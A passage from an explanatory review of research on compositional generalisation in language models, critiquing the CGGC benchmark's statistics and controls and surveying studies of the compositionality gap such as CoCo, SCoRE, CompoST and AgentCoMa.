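On all eight measures, the gap was smallest for transitive graphs, larger for common-source graphs and largest for common-target graphs. On coverage, transitive and common-source graphs differed by only 0.10 points, while the gap for common-target graphs was noticeably larger. Fu and Frank suggest that transitive structures are more common and easier to put into a natural sentence. They checked that the graphs were similar in size, with an average of 8.5 concepts for transitive items and just over nine for the others.

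Part of the ordering may come from how ConceptNet words its facts. Saying that an engine and a wheel are both parts of a car gives two links with a common target. Saying that a car has an engine and a wheel gives two links with a common source, though only the relation's name and the direction of the arrows have changed. The path search also ignores direction, so an item's shape depends on how the facts were entered in ConceptNet and how Fu and Frank merged PartOf into HasA. A model that reads the relation names along with the arrows might still find one wording harder, but that finding would be about the notation rather than the structure of the facts.

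They also tested whether it matters how the demonstrations group the relations. For an item that needs Causes, IsA, HasProperty and UsedFor, one set of demonstrations could show Causes alone and the other three together, while another could show the relations in two pairs. The scores differed only slightly, and Fu and Frank conclude that the grouping has no significant effect.

In their third analysis, Fu and Frank ranked the relation types by frequency in the graphs and by Llama 2's performance on them, then compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap. This measure is based on the share of entries two lists have in common, first at the top and then over progressively longer stretches, with more weight on the top. Identical rankings score 1. The average overlap with frequency was 0.544 for the in-distribution scores, 0.517 for the out-of-distribution scores and 0.453 for the gap. They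 read this as a moderate correlation and say that models generalise more easily to combinations of frequent relations.

That reading is too generous. Both lists contain the same 13 relation types, so they overlap even if their orders are unrelated. Two random orders share on average 1/13 of their entries in the first place, 2/13 over the first two places, and so on up to complete agreement over the full list. If each of these overlaps counted equally, the average would be 7/13, or 0.54. The measure gives more weight to the top of the lists, which lowers this figure by an amount that depends on a setting the paper does not report. Without that setting, readers cannot tell whether 0.5 is better than chance. The lower value for the gap does fit Fu and Frank's more cautious remark that frequency affects the quality of the sentences more than it affects generalisation.

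### Arranging the demonstrations

Because the shapes seemed to differ in difficulty, Fu and Frank chose the demonstrations by shape. Some prompts contained demonstrations of only one shape, while others contained all three, ordered either from easiest to hardest (transitive, common source, common target) or the reverse.

| Demonstrations | Coverage | SPICE | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive only | 66.63 | 20.1 | 6.10 |
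| Common source only | 66.43 | 20.6 | 6.12 |
| Common target only | 66.58 | 21.1 | 6.01 |
| All three, hard to easy | 73.06 | 24.4 | 7.25 |
| All three, easy to hard | 79.98 | 27.2 | 7.65 |

When all the demonstrations had the same graph shape, the choice of shape made almost no difference. Mixing shapes raised coverage by about 6.5 points even in the unfavourable order, and putting the easy shapes first added another 6.9. The easy-to-hard order had a smaller advantage on some other measures, such as ROUGE-2, where it scored 7.11 against 7.04.

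These gains are larger than the gap they were supposed to reduce. In the main experiment, Llama 2 covered 71.79% of the concepts with in-distribution demonstrations and 67.75% without them. With mixed demonstrations in a good order, it covered 79.98%. The two experiments may differ in other ways, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that Llama 2's score depends at least as much on the variety and order of the demonstrations as on whether they share the item's combination. Fu and Frank did not test the same arrangement with in-distribution demonstrations, so it is unclear whether it helps specifically with new combinations or improves all answers. They also did not test mixed shapes in random order, so the separate effect of difficulty remains uncertain.

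The result agrees with the finding on COGS that a greater variety of sentence structures helps networks generalise. It also agrees with Fu's dissertation, *Understanding and Improving the Compositional Generalization Abilities of LLMs in Reasoning*, defended in February 2025. Fu reports that models handle new combinations of logical inferences when they already know how to combine the parts, and that a few minimal examples of combining them help considerably when they don't. Training in order of increasing difficulty also helps when a model learns several subtasks one after another.

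### Later models

GPT-J dates from 2021, the other open models in CGGC from 2023, and GPT-4o from 2024. All are several generations behind the models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published CGGC results for a newer model, although Fu and Frank released their code and data. The scores therefore show how small open models performed in 2023 and 2024.

The closest later evidence comes from the original CommonGen task, which has no graphs. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested 36 models on 192 sets of four concepts. They also told the models to use the concepts in a specified order. They tested all 24 orders of each set with six versions of the instruction, for a total of 27,648 prompts. For dog, catch, throw and frisbee, in that order, "A dog leaps to catch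 a thrown frisbee" is a correct answer.

Concept coverage, regardless of order, depended heavily on model size. Llama 3.1 covered 72.10% of the concepts with 8 billion parameters, 95.69% with 70 billion and 98.91% with 405 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model did no better than Llama 2 had done on CGGC, although Sakai and colleagues gave their models no demonstrations. Some other small models did much better, such as Qwen2.5 7B, which covered 87.80%.

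Keeping the order was harder. Even the best model, the largest Llama 3.1, included all the concepts in the right order in only about 75% of its sentences. The figure was 19% when the prompt did not request a particular order, so the model was clearly responding to the instruction. Many models tended to use certain orders and sometimes wrote the same sentence whatever order the prompt specified. Sakai and colleagues see this as a limit on both compositional generalisation and the ability to follow instructions, but their test does not separate the two. It also has no in-distribution condition, so it cannot measure the kind of gap that CGGC does.

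In *Divergent Thinking*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used CommonGen-Lite, the small version of the test set from which Sakai and colleagues took their concepts. They found that combining more of a model's attempts can make the result worse, because the attempts tend to be similar and repeat the same errors. Combining attempts that differed in meaning raised the SPICE score by more than 10%.

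Coverage would be a poor main measure for a new run of CGGC. GPT-4o already included almost 98% of the concepts in 2024, so a stronger model would have little room to improve or to show a gap. Plausibility would leave more room, since GPT-4o's best score was 2.56 out of 3.

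## Whether the CGGC gap shows a failure to compose

Fu and Frank take the gap between their two conditions as evidence that language models lack some ability to compose. That conclusion follows only if the new combination of relations causes the gap, but several other causes could produce the same scores.

### The case for a failure

For each test item, the model receives the same concepts, graph and instruction in both conditions, and only the four solved examples differ. The out-of-distribution examples still include every relation type that the item needs. A model that can recombine known parts should be able to take HasA from one example and AtLocation from another, so the absence of that pair from the examples should not lower its score. However, the out-of-distribution score was lower in all 64 comparisons, which covered eight models on eight measures.

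A sentence that shares more words with the reference does better on most of the measures at once, so these 64 results are not independent evidence. The human ratings are a better check because the annotators did not compare the sentences with a reference, and all 16 of their average ratings fell too.

Faulty links in the graphs and a model's generally poor writing also cannot explain the gap, because they hurt both conditions. Apart from chance, only a difference between the two sets of examples can produce a gap.

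### How much of the gap could be chance

Fu and Frank mention significance tests for graph shapes and for the order of examples, but they give no margin of error for the gap itself. Such omissions are common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The estimates below are therefore derived from the published figures rather than reported by Fu and Frank.

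The gaps for the seven open models are too large to be plausibly explained by chance in the choice of items. CGGC has 7,728 test items. Even if one discards the 45% that the verification model filtered out and treats each remaining sentence as a single all-or-nothing result, the standard error of a coverage gap is about one point, while the smallest gap among these models is 4.04 points.

GPT-4o is different because it answered only 100 items. Suppose each item had three concepts, the smallest size in CGGC. The model then had to include 300 concepts, and its gap of 2.51 points comes to about eight of them. If the concepts are independent, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p) / 300), which is 0.87 points for the in-distribution score of 97.68% and 1.24 points for the out-of-distribution score of 95.17%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.87² + 1.24²), or about 1.5 points.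 The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 5.5 points, which includes zero.

Two corrections would change the standard error, one raising it and the other lowering it. Concepts in the same sentence probably succeed or fail together, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that ignoring such groups made the standard error three times too small on one reading test. But if the same 100 items were used in both conditions, the scores should be compared item by item, which removes differences in difficulty between items. By Miller's formula for paired comparisons, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores would lower the standard error to 1.1 points, and the gap would just pass the usual threshold for significance. We would need the item-by-item results to tell which correction is larger. GPT-4o's other seven automatic scores and its four human ratings also fell,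 so a real gap is likely, but its size is uncertain.

The human plausibility ratings used a scale from 1 to 3, with 50 sentences in each group. For both Llama 2 and GPT-4o, the standard error of the difference between groups is therefore at most about 0.18, however the ratings were spread. Llama 2's fall of 0.82 is more than four times that, so it is not chance. GPT-4o's fall of 0.32 is less than twice that, so this calculation can't rule out chance.

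### Closer examples

The out-of-distribution prompt contains no example of the item's pair of relations, but the model's training data almost certainly did. Many English sentences say where a thing is and what it has or contains. Most CGGC references are also captions that Lin and colleagues took from existing collections, so some of those exact sentences may have been in the training data. The model's weights are the same in both conditions, so any ability to compose that it already has is the same too. The gap therefore measures how much four examples of a combination help a model whose training data probably contained that combination many times.

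A low out-of-distribution score is therefore hard to blame on novelty.

An example with the same relations as the test item often has a similar sentence pattern. A model that has just read "He puts a cup of tea on the table" can produce "He puts a cheese pizza in an oven" by changing the nouns and the preposition. Examples about a dog's tail and a canoe offer no such pattern, so the model has to construct the sentence itself, which is harder whether or not it can combine relations.

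Prompt designers use this effect. Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, studied translating sentences into formal programs. They note that prompts for this task typically contain examples similar to the input, but that compositional tests often have no example similar enough. Choosing varied examples that together covered the structures in the answer substantially improved results.

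Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, show how the matching may work. They tested 12 open models on nine tasks, each combining two simple ones. In one, an asterisk before a pair of words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after the pair means "swap the words". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The prompt contained examples of each simple task and some of the combined task.

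More examples of the combined task raised accuracy, but more examples of the simple tasks usually lowered it. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy dropped by 7.5% when the number of examples of each simple task increased from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two tasks, especially when the prompt held more examples of that task. When Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols in the combined examples and the question with brackets, the number of simple examples had little effect. The models mostly used the symbols rather than the words to select which examples to imitate.

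In CGGC, relation names such as HasA and AtLocation could act like the asterisk and the hash sign. An item with both names would match an in-distribution example completely but an out-of-distribution example only in part. Nobody has tested this on CGGC, but it would explain both the gap and the less plausible sentences, because a model that imitates an example about tails and wagging may write the wrong kind of sentence about a pizza.

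A defender of Fu and Frank's reading can answer that a model that needs an example of the combination has failed to compose. This reply has some merit, and Liu and colleagues' results fit the view that models match familiar fragments. But a person who composes well would also write a more caption-like sentence after reading four captions of the right kind. Fu and Frank did not give the two sets of examples to people, so we don't know how much people normally gain from the right examples. They also report no scores without examples. If the out-of-distribution examples lowered the scores, as simple examples did in Liu and colleagues' tests, part of the gap would come from misleading examples rather than a missing ability.

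### Scores tied to one sentence

Seven of the eight automatic measures compare the answer with reference sentences, and CGGC has only about two references per concept set. "A cheese pizza is baking in the oven" expresses both relations, but it shares no four-word sequence with "He puts a cheese pizza in an oven" and only one three-word sequence, "a cheese pizza". In-distribution examples can raise such scores by steering a model towards the reference wording, even if the sentence it would have written without them was just as good. Dankers and colleagues found the same problem in translation, where many changes that looked like failures were acceptable rephrasings.

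The reference sentences also influence which examples are chosen. Fu and Frank's method picks the links in a graph by their similarity to the reference sentence. These links determine the item's label, and the label determines which examples count as in-distribution. Two items can therefore share a label partly because their references describe similar situations. Both conditions use the same graph, but their examples are selected differently, which favours the in-distribution condition.

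Overlap with a reference cannot fully explain the gap, because coverage and the human ratings do not depend on it. The seven other measures add little to the argument because they do depend on it.

### Whether the models used the graph

The gap can show a failure to combine relations only if the models use them. Running the test without the graph would check this directly. Fu and Frank count how many new words the references need with and without the graph, but they report no model scores without it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2020) made this kind of comparison on a similar task, CommonGen, in *Lexically-constrained Text Generation through Commonsense Knowledge Extraction and Injection*. They added ConceptNet relations to a model and ran several ablations, removing parts of the system to see what each contributed. They concluded that the relations brought the sentences closer to human understanding.

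Results from CommonGen suggest that models can include the concepts without a graph. When Sakai and colleagues tested GPT-4o with no graph, no examples and no required order, it covered 93.6% of the concepts. With a required order and a single example, it covered 98.6%, slightly more than its in-distribution score on CGGC. CommonGen and CGGC use different items, so this is only a hint that a graph can add little to GPT-4o's coverage.

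Fu and Frank relied instead on their verification model. If its accuracy of 90.21% applies to each relation separately and its errors are independent, a perfect sentence with n relations has a 0.9021^n chance of passing. This calculation is not in the CGGC paper either.

| Relations to check | Basis | Perfect sentences rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | relations in the pizza example | 19 |
| 4.63 | average number of relation types in a graph | 38 |
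| 7.73 | average number of links in a graph | 55 |

The filter rejected 44% to 45% of every open model's answers, however many concepts the model left out. It would reject the same share of perfect sentences with between five and six relations each, so the rate probably reflects the filter's errors more than the models'. If the filter's errors cluster in difficult items, it would reject fewer perfect sentences than the table suggests, so the table's figures are only rough estimates.

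Two simple checks would help test the verification model. The first runs it on the human-written references, nearly all of which should pass. The second pairs each item's concepts with an unrelated sentence, and if the model still confirms the relation, it is not basing its answer on the sentence.

### Composing and following instructions

When a model leaves a concept out of its sentence, it may have been unable to fit the concept in, or it may not have treated including every concept as a requirement. CGGC's instruction asks for a natural sentence "with the provided concepts" but does not say that all of them must appear, so the model has to infer this from the examples.

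Ordered CommonGen, the 2025 benchmark by Sakai and colleagues in which models write a sentence using four concepts in a given order, shows how much such wording matters. Two of the six versions of the instruction asked for a sentence "about" the concepts before stating the order requirement, and the 36 models covered 77% to 78% of the concepts on average. The other four asked for a sentence with all of them, and coverage was 81% to 86%. The lowest and highest versions differ by almost nine points, as much as the typical coverage gap in CGGC.

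When Sakai and colleagues added the words "in the specified order", coverage regardless of order rose for 35 of the 36 models, even though the task was harder. GPT-4o gained 3.12 points, more than its gap on CGGC. The extra words cannot have improved the models' ability to combine concepts, so some of the earlier omissions must have had another cause. Fu and Frank used the same instruction in both conditions, so wording alone did not create their gap. But coverage measures attention to the request as well as composition, and closer examples may make the request clearer.

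The scores for word order mix the two abilities even more. Without examples, the largest Llama 3.1 scored highest, at about 75%, and GPT-4o scored 55%. Sakai and colleagues then put one example in the prompt, "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." Any four words in any order fit this pattern, so a model that copied it would succeed every time with almost no composing. The largest Llama 3.1 rose to 88%, but 31 of the 36 models did worse with the example. Many wrote a more natural sentence with the words in a different order. These models could build a sentence, but they either didn't follow the instruction or failed to recognise that the example offered a general solution.

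Some of the difficulty does come from building the sentence. With the same instructions, models covered 91% of the concepts when all four were nouns and only 37% when all four were verbs. Extra reasoning also seems to help. On one version of the instruction, the early reasoning model o1-mini got the order right in 85% of its sentences, compared with 49% for GPT-4o-mini. The benchmark results don't show whether that gain comes from better composing or closer attention to the instruction.

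### What a stronger test would control

Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring skills that a task requires but isn't meant to test. If a task requires models to follow complex instructions, researchers should test that skill on its own. If it requires knowledge of the world, they should test the knowledge first and adjust the scores. For CGGC, this would mean using an instruction that explicitly asks for every concept and including items with only one relation. If models already fail on HasA or AtLocation alone, failing on the pair is little evidence of a failure to compose.

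A new version would also need better statistics. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, a comparison with no true difference to find. In CGGC, researchers could run one by scoring each item twice with two separate selections of in-distribution examples. The difference between the two scores would show how much variation comes from the choice of examples alone. The paper also cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so a margin based on items alone would probably not be enough.

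The other controls concern the cause of the gap, and the three views predict different results for them. To separate relations from wording, researchers could use an example such as "He puts a fresh egg in a pan". It combines HasProperty with AtLocation, so it counts as out-of-distribution for the pizza item, but its wording is as close to that item as the sentence about tea is. To check whether models use the graph, researchers could remove it or change it to place the pizza in a library.

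| Change to the test | If models match familiar fragments | If models compose under the right conditions | If the gap comes from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the graph or give it unusual links | Sentences describe the usual scene whatever the graph contains | Sentences follow the graph, even to an unusual scene | The gap is as large without the graph as with it |
| Make the wording of the examples equally close in both conditions | The gap shrinks, but unfamiliar combinations stay hard | Scores depend on whether the examples cover the relations | The gap disappears |
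| Sort items by how often their combination occurs in training text | Scores fall as combinations become rarer | Scores hold up as long as each relation is common | The gap does not depend on how rare the combination is |
| Ask for every concept and let the model plan first | Rare combinations still fail | Planning closes most of the gap | The clearer request alone closes most of the coverage gap |

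Equalising the wording cannot fully separate the fragment-matching view from the view that the test is at fault, because under both views models imitate the closest example. Sorting items by frequency separates them better, but it requires a model with searchable training data and a way to recognise a combination of relations in ordinary text, where "cheese pizza" expresses HasA without the word "has". The remaining controls need much less new work, and researchers could run most of them on the data that Fu and Frank have released.

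## Whether failures come from missing knowledge or from combining it

Fu and Frank never test a model on HasA or AtLocation alone. When a model writes a poor sentence about the pizza, it may not have learned where people put pizzas, or it may have learned this but be unable to use it in a sentence that also mentions the cheese. Training on more facts would help only in the first case.

Some researchers test whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to combine it by asking about each part of a question separately, then looking only at the combined questions whose parts it got right. Others put the required knowledge in the prompt, so that the model cannot be missing it.

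### The compositionality gap

In 2023, Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, the standard measure for testing parts separately. It uses two-hop questions, which need an intermediate answer that the question does not state. To answer "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?", a model has to know that Hamlet's country is Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen. Among the two-hop questions whose two sub-questions a model answers correctly, the compositionality gap is the share it gets wrong.

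*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 20 two-hop questions. The model answered all 40 sub-questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, a gap of 40%. When the combined questions were phrased differently, it got 14 right, and the gap fell to 30%. A typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark", instead of the final one.

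Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and the models consistently failed to combine facts they knew. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement on newer models with four tasks. The models had to translate the opposite of a word into Spanish, add 100 to a number and double the result, name the capital of the country where a park lies, and give the birth year of a book's author. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, such as a book title followed by its author's birth year, and then a new case.

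| Model | Compositionality gap (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 39 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 74 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 49 |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31 |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less, and the instruction-trained Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters did no better than the one with 70 billion. The gap also depends heavily on the task, ranging from 20% to 100% across a longer list of 18 tasks for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. Some of these errors may come from misreading the task, because in the main runs the model had to work out what to do from the ten examples alone.

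*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports little or no gap on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-hop questions by Press and colleagues. When models answered a question wrongly, they usually failed one of its sub-questions too, so the main problem was missing knowledge. The most likely reason this differs from Khandelwal and Pavlick's result is that Alazraki and colleagues had every model write out its reasoning, while Khandelwal and Pavlick's ordinary models had to answer at once. Once a model has written an intermediate answer such as "Denmark", it only has to answer a single-fact question.

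Written reasoning did not close the gap on the questions that Alazraki and colleagues wrote themselves. Each question combines a common-sense choice with one arithmetic operation. In one example, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. All electrical items go into a weatherproof cabinet, and the model must count them. The common-sense sub-question is which items go into the cabinet. The arithmetic sub-question lists the drill, the cords and the blower and asks for the total, which is 5.

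Of the 61 models, the median model answered more than 85% of each kind of sub-question correctly and got both right for nearly 75% of the items, but it answered only 42% of the combined questions correctly. The table gives some individual results. Here the gap is a difference in percentage points, which differs slightly from the measure used by Press and colleagues because a model can also answer a combined question correctly after failing one of its parts.

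| Who answered | Both parts right (%) | Combined question right (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.9 | 60.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 90.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| SimpleRL 8B | 56.7 | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| People without special training | 78.9 | 82.8 | −3.9 |

People did slightly better on the combined questions than on the pairs of parts. This is possible because nobody received both a combined question and its parts, so one person's careless answer could make a pair count as wrong. The comparison still shows that the combined questions are not inherently harder for people.

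Alazraki and colleagues found that questions mixing the two kinds of reasoning are rare in training data, which fits the view that models match familiar fragments. The combined question also doesn't state that the electrical items must be identified before anything is added, so a model has to work out which steps to combine as well as carry them out. Qi and colleagues' small networks also had trouble working out the steps on their puzzle boards.

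### How firmly a model has to know the parts

A gap computed from single answers can still include failures caused by missing knowledge. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, point out that a model may get a sub-question right once without knowing the answer reliably, and then get the same fact wrong inside a longer question. They therefore require the model to answer several rephrasings of each fact consistently and correctly, and also to answer each sub-question. Their questions concern dates and the order of events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first, and each needs two to 11 facts.

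Between 15% and 44% of the items that passed the usual sub-question test failed the stability test. Removing them lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unreliable knowledge therefore explains some of the measured failures, but many remain.

Three models with stability rates between 88% and 90% differed greatly on questions that needed only two facts. Qwen3-8B failed none of its 17 qualifying questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. The samples are small, but the gap between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 is very unlikely to be chance. On questions that needed six facts, every model in the comparison failed at least two thirds of the time, although accumulated slips would also raise that figure.

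Letting the models reason in writing removed 70% to 75% of the failures on items that had passed both tests. In most of these cases, then, the models could combine the facts when they could write down intermediate results. The remaining failures are more likely to reflect a real inability to combine facts, though Yu and colleagues note that formatting errors and distraction can also inflate their number.

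Two other studies also found that models can know the individual facts and still fail to combine them. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed up to 18% of two-hop questions even though they had answered both sub-questions correctly. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used a set of 100,000 people and questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For people whose facts had never appeared in combination during training, baseline models answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but rarely answered the combined question, even when they knew both the friend and the friend's birthday.

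### Questions drawn from commonsense graphs

Each link in a knowledge graph is a separate fact, so it is easy to produce combined questions together with their parts. Researchers have built three large tests this way from everyday facts, but only CoCo evaluates the model on the parts separately.

The earliest is COM2, from Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs*. Its facts come from a version of ATOMIC, a graph of everyday events and their causes and effects. In ATOMIC, "PersonX" stands for anyone, and the relation xEffect links an event to what happens to that person as a result. A logical query describes the answer by the links it must have. An intersection query looks for something that two links have in common, as in this example, where the first link is in ATOMIC and the second is invented:

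```
Find V such that
    (PersonX played a football game, xEffect, V)
and (PersonX stayed up all night,    xEffect, V)
```

A suitable V is "feel tired". Fang and colleagues turn such a query into a short story, either by joining the events with a word like "and" or "then" or by having ChatGPT add some context. The model reads that PersonX played football and stayed up all night, and has to choose the effect from a list. A projection query follows a chain instead. Playing football makes PersonX tired, and being tired makes PersonX want to rest. The question asks what PersonX wants after the effect of the game, without mentioning tiredness, and the answer is "take a rest".

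Many events in ATOMIC had too few links to supply such questions, so Fang and colleagues merged events with similar meanings, which raised the number of two-step chains from 7,382 to 405,492. They also used a model that scores plausibility to remove about a tenth of the links. Crowd workers then judged the options for 1,317 test questions. Each question has five options, one of which is that none of the others is correct.

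| Model | No examples (%) | Eight examples and written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.74 | 54.37 |
| GPT-4 | 44.64 | 57.40 |

Guessing would give 20%. A much smaller model that Fang and colleagues trained on similar questions reached 63.78%. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores are from 2023 versions, so they are of historical interest.

COM2 cannot show why a model failed, because Fang and colleagues did not ask about the two events separately. Their error analysis partly explains the failures. They inspected 60 answers from a Llama 2 model they had trained only on single ATOMIC facts. Of these, 29 were plausible, 23 were false, and eight fitted only one of the links. In those eight cases the model apparently had one fact but did not use the other. After training that included intersection queries, only two or three answers in 60 had this error.

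The crowd workers accepted the graph's answer only 52.1% of the time. Two links that are each reasonable may not give a reasonable answer together, because each holds only in typical situations. Someone who is tired usually wants to rest, but perhaps not in the middle of a football final. A model can therefore know both facts, combine them as the graph does, and still give an answer that a human judge rejects.

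CoCo, short for "consistency of commonsense", uses ATOMIC and the same kinds of query. *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of CoCo's 7,942 combined questions with the two or three single-fact questions it depends on. For the football chain, these are what effect the game has on PersonX and what PersonX wants to do when tired. Another 18,000 items test single facts alone, and 13,060 test whether a model can apply a fact about a specific event, such as a football game, to a broader idea, such as tiring events.

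The pairing allows two measures that a plain accuracy score hides:

- AppScore is the share of combined questions that the model gets right, counting only those for which it knows all the single facts.
- FaiScore is the share of its right answers to combined questions for which it knows all the single facts.

Suppose a model answers 100 combined questions and knows all the facts needed for 60 of them. It gets 45 of those 60 right, and 10 of the other 40, so its plain accuracy is 55%. Its AppScore is the share it gets right when it knows all the facts, which is 45/60, or 75%. The compositionality gap is one minus the AppScore, here 25%. Its FaiScore is the share of its right answers for which it knows all the facts, which is 45/55, or 82%. The other ten right answers lower the FaiScore. They cannot come from combining the facts, because the model lacks at least one of them, but may come from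 guessing or from having seen the question before.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested seven models and found that the benchmark was generally very challenging for them. Their KnowCoT prompt asks the model to identify the core event, recall the relevant facts and then deduce the answer. It made the models considerably more consistent, especially GPT-4. Because the prompt supplies no new facts, the improvement suggests that the models often had the knowledge but did not use it.

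CoCo's scores are less exact than its definitions suggest, for two reasons. A model that guesses on a five-option question will be right a fifth of the time, so some facts count as known when they are not. Yu and colleagues' stability test addresses this problem. The combined questions are also generated automatically, with a plausibility filter. One of the researchers answered 100 random CoCo questions and got 87% right, so some of a model's errors are probably due to errors in the questions.

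SCoRE has the longest reasoning chains. This benchmark contains 100,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English that take between one and 30 reasoning steps, 7.28 on average. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (*SCoRE*, 2026) built a small knowledge base by hand, with 707 entities and 939 rules, and a program that derives new facts from it until it can derive no more. The program then picks enough statements to leave only one possible answer.

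In one example, Jack learns Japanese on Monday and plays badminton on Wednesday. He has a group meeting two days after Japanese and cleans his room one day after the meeting. The question is what he does four days after cleaning. The meeting is on Wednesday and the cleaning on Thursday, so four days later it is Monday again and he learns Japanese. The only everyday knowledge involved is that the days of the week repeat.

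| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 69.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.55 |
| GPT-4o | 44.83 |
| o3-mini | 42.41 |
| People, average | 82.36 |
| People, best | 93.33 |

The 13 models averaged 47.91% on the hardest third of the difficulty scale. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models probably score higher.

Every SCoRE question is labelled with the entities, properties and relations it uses and the length of its chain, but Zhan and colleagues did not test whether a model knew each of these facts alone. They attribute errors to rare knowledge, self-contradiction and reading too much into simple questions, so missing knowledge and faulty combination both contribute, in unknown proportions. The scores by language suggest that missing knowledge matters a good deal. On questions about social relationships, o3-mini got 70.00% right in English and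 24.67% in Chinese, although the same method produced both sets. Its ability to chain relations should not depend on the language, so the gap may come from its grasp of the words for those relations.

### Supplying the parts

If every necessary fact is in the prompt, ignorance cannot explain a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 165 questions about invented people, places and quantities. The model answered all the sub-questions correctly for only 36 of them, so it often misread facts that were in front of it. Of those 36, it got at least 28 combined questions wrong. (That is the sum of the figures for each type of question. The paper's own total, 88.9%, would be 32.)

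*Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* tests models that draw on knowledge graphs, and it also avoids facts that might already be stored in the models' weights. The models did poorly on new combinations of familiar components and on sequences longer than those in their training data.

*CompoST* applies the idea to the interpretation of questions. The model has to translate a question into a query in SPARQL, a formal language for searching knowledge graphs, over DBpedia, a graph of facts about people, places and organisations. One item asks for the person who is married to a child of Marian Shields Robinson and is also a parent of Malia Obama. The query has to contain three links:

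```
Marian Shields Robinson --child-->  X
X                       --spouse--> answer
Malia Obama             --parent--> answer
```

The benchmark also contains the questions "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?", each with its query. Together, they contain every link that the longer question needs. The benchmark has three datasets of 2,803 questions. In the easiest, the training items include pieces with up to 75% of the links in a full pattern. In the other two, the limits are 50% and 25%, so the model has to assemble more of the query itself.

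The researchers scored the queries with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model omits correct results or adds wrong ones. The score fell from 0.45 on the easiest dataset to 0.26 and then to 0.09. Even when the prompt contained all the information needed to answer, no model scored above 0.57 on the easiest dataset.

Missing knowledge of DBpedia is unlikely to explain these results. CompoST ensures that the model has seen the parts, but not that it can translate each one correctly by itself. A model that is unreliable at writing SPARQL would do worse on longer queries for that reason alone.

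*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can solve the steps of a problem separately, and whether giving them the steps helps them solve the whole. A strong model, GPT-5.4, split 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps. Six other models then attempted each step alone. They also attempted the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with both the list and the answers to the steps. Each model had eight tries at each step and each version of the whole problem, and one correct try counted as solving it.

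Each model had problems, 33% to 48% of the total, where it solved every step separately but never solved the whole problem, even when the prompt included the answers to the steps. The range was 24% to 37% after Wang and colleagues removed cases with likely grading errors. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts, but failed all eight attempts at the whole problem despite being given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts.

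This is a stricter test than that of Press and colleagues, but the percentages do not carry over to mathematics in general, because Wang and colleagues chose problems whose steps an early version of Qwen3-8B could solve but which it could not solve as a whole. The test of the steps is lenient, since a model that solves a step only 30% of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. It also leaves out the last step, which joins the intermediate results, because its answer would give away the solution. Some failures may therefore reflect a difficult last step rather than a general weakness at combining steps.

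The list of steps helped a good deal even without the answers. On 35 problems from another collection, it raised the success rate per attempt from 10.0% to 37.9%, while a list from an unrelated problem gave 7.9%. Many failures in mathematics thus come from not finding the right parts to combine, rather than from not knowing the parts or being unable to combine them.

When models have to look up the facts themselves, they differ in how often they fail to find them and how often they fail to use them. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), which uses scientific multi-hop questions, GPT-4o had found the correct evidence in 193 of its 214 wrong answers but failed to use it properly. GPT-5 more often failed to find the evidence.

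### When several tasks share a prompt

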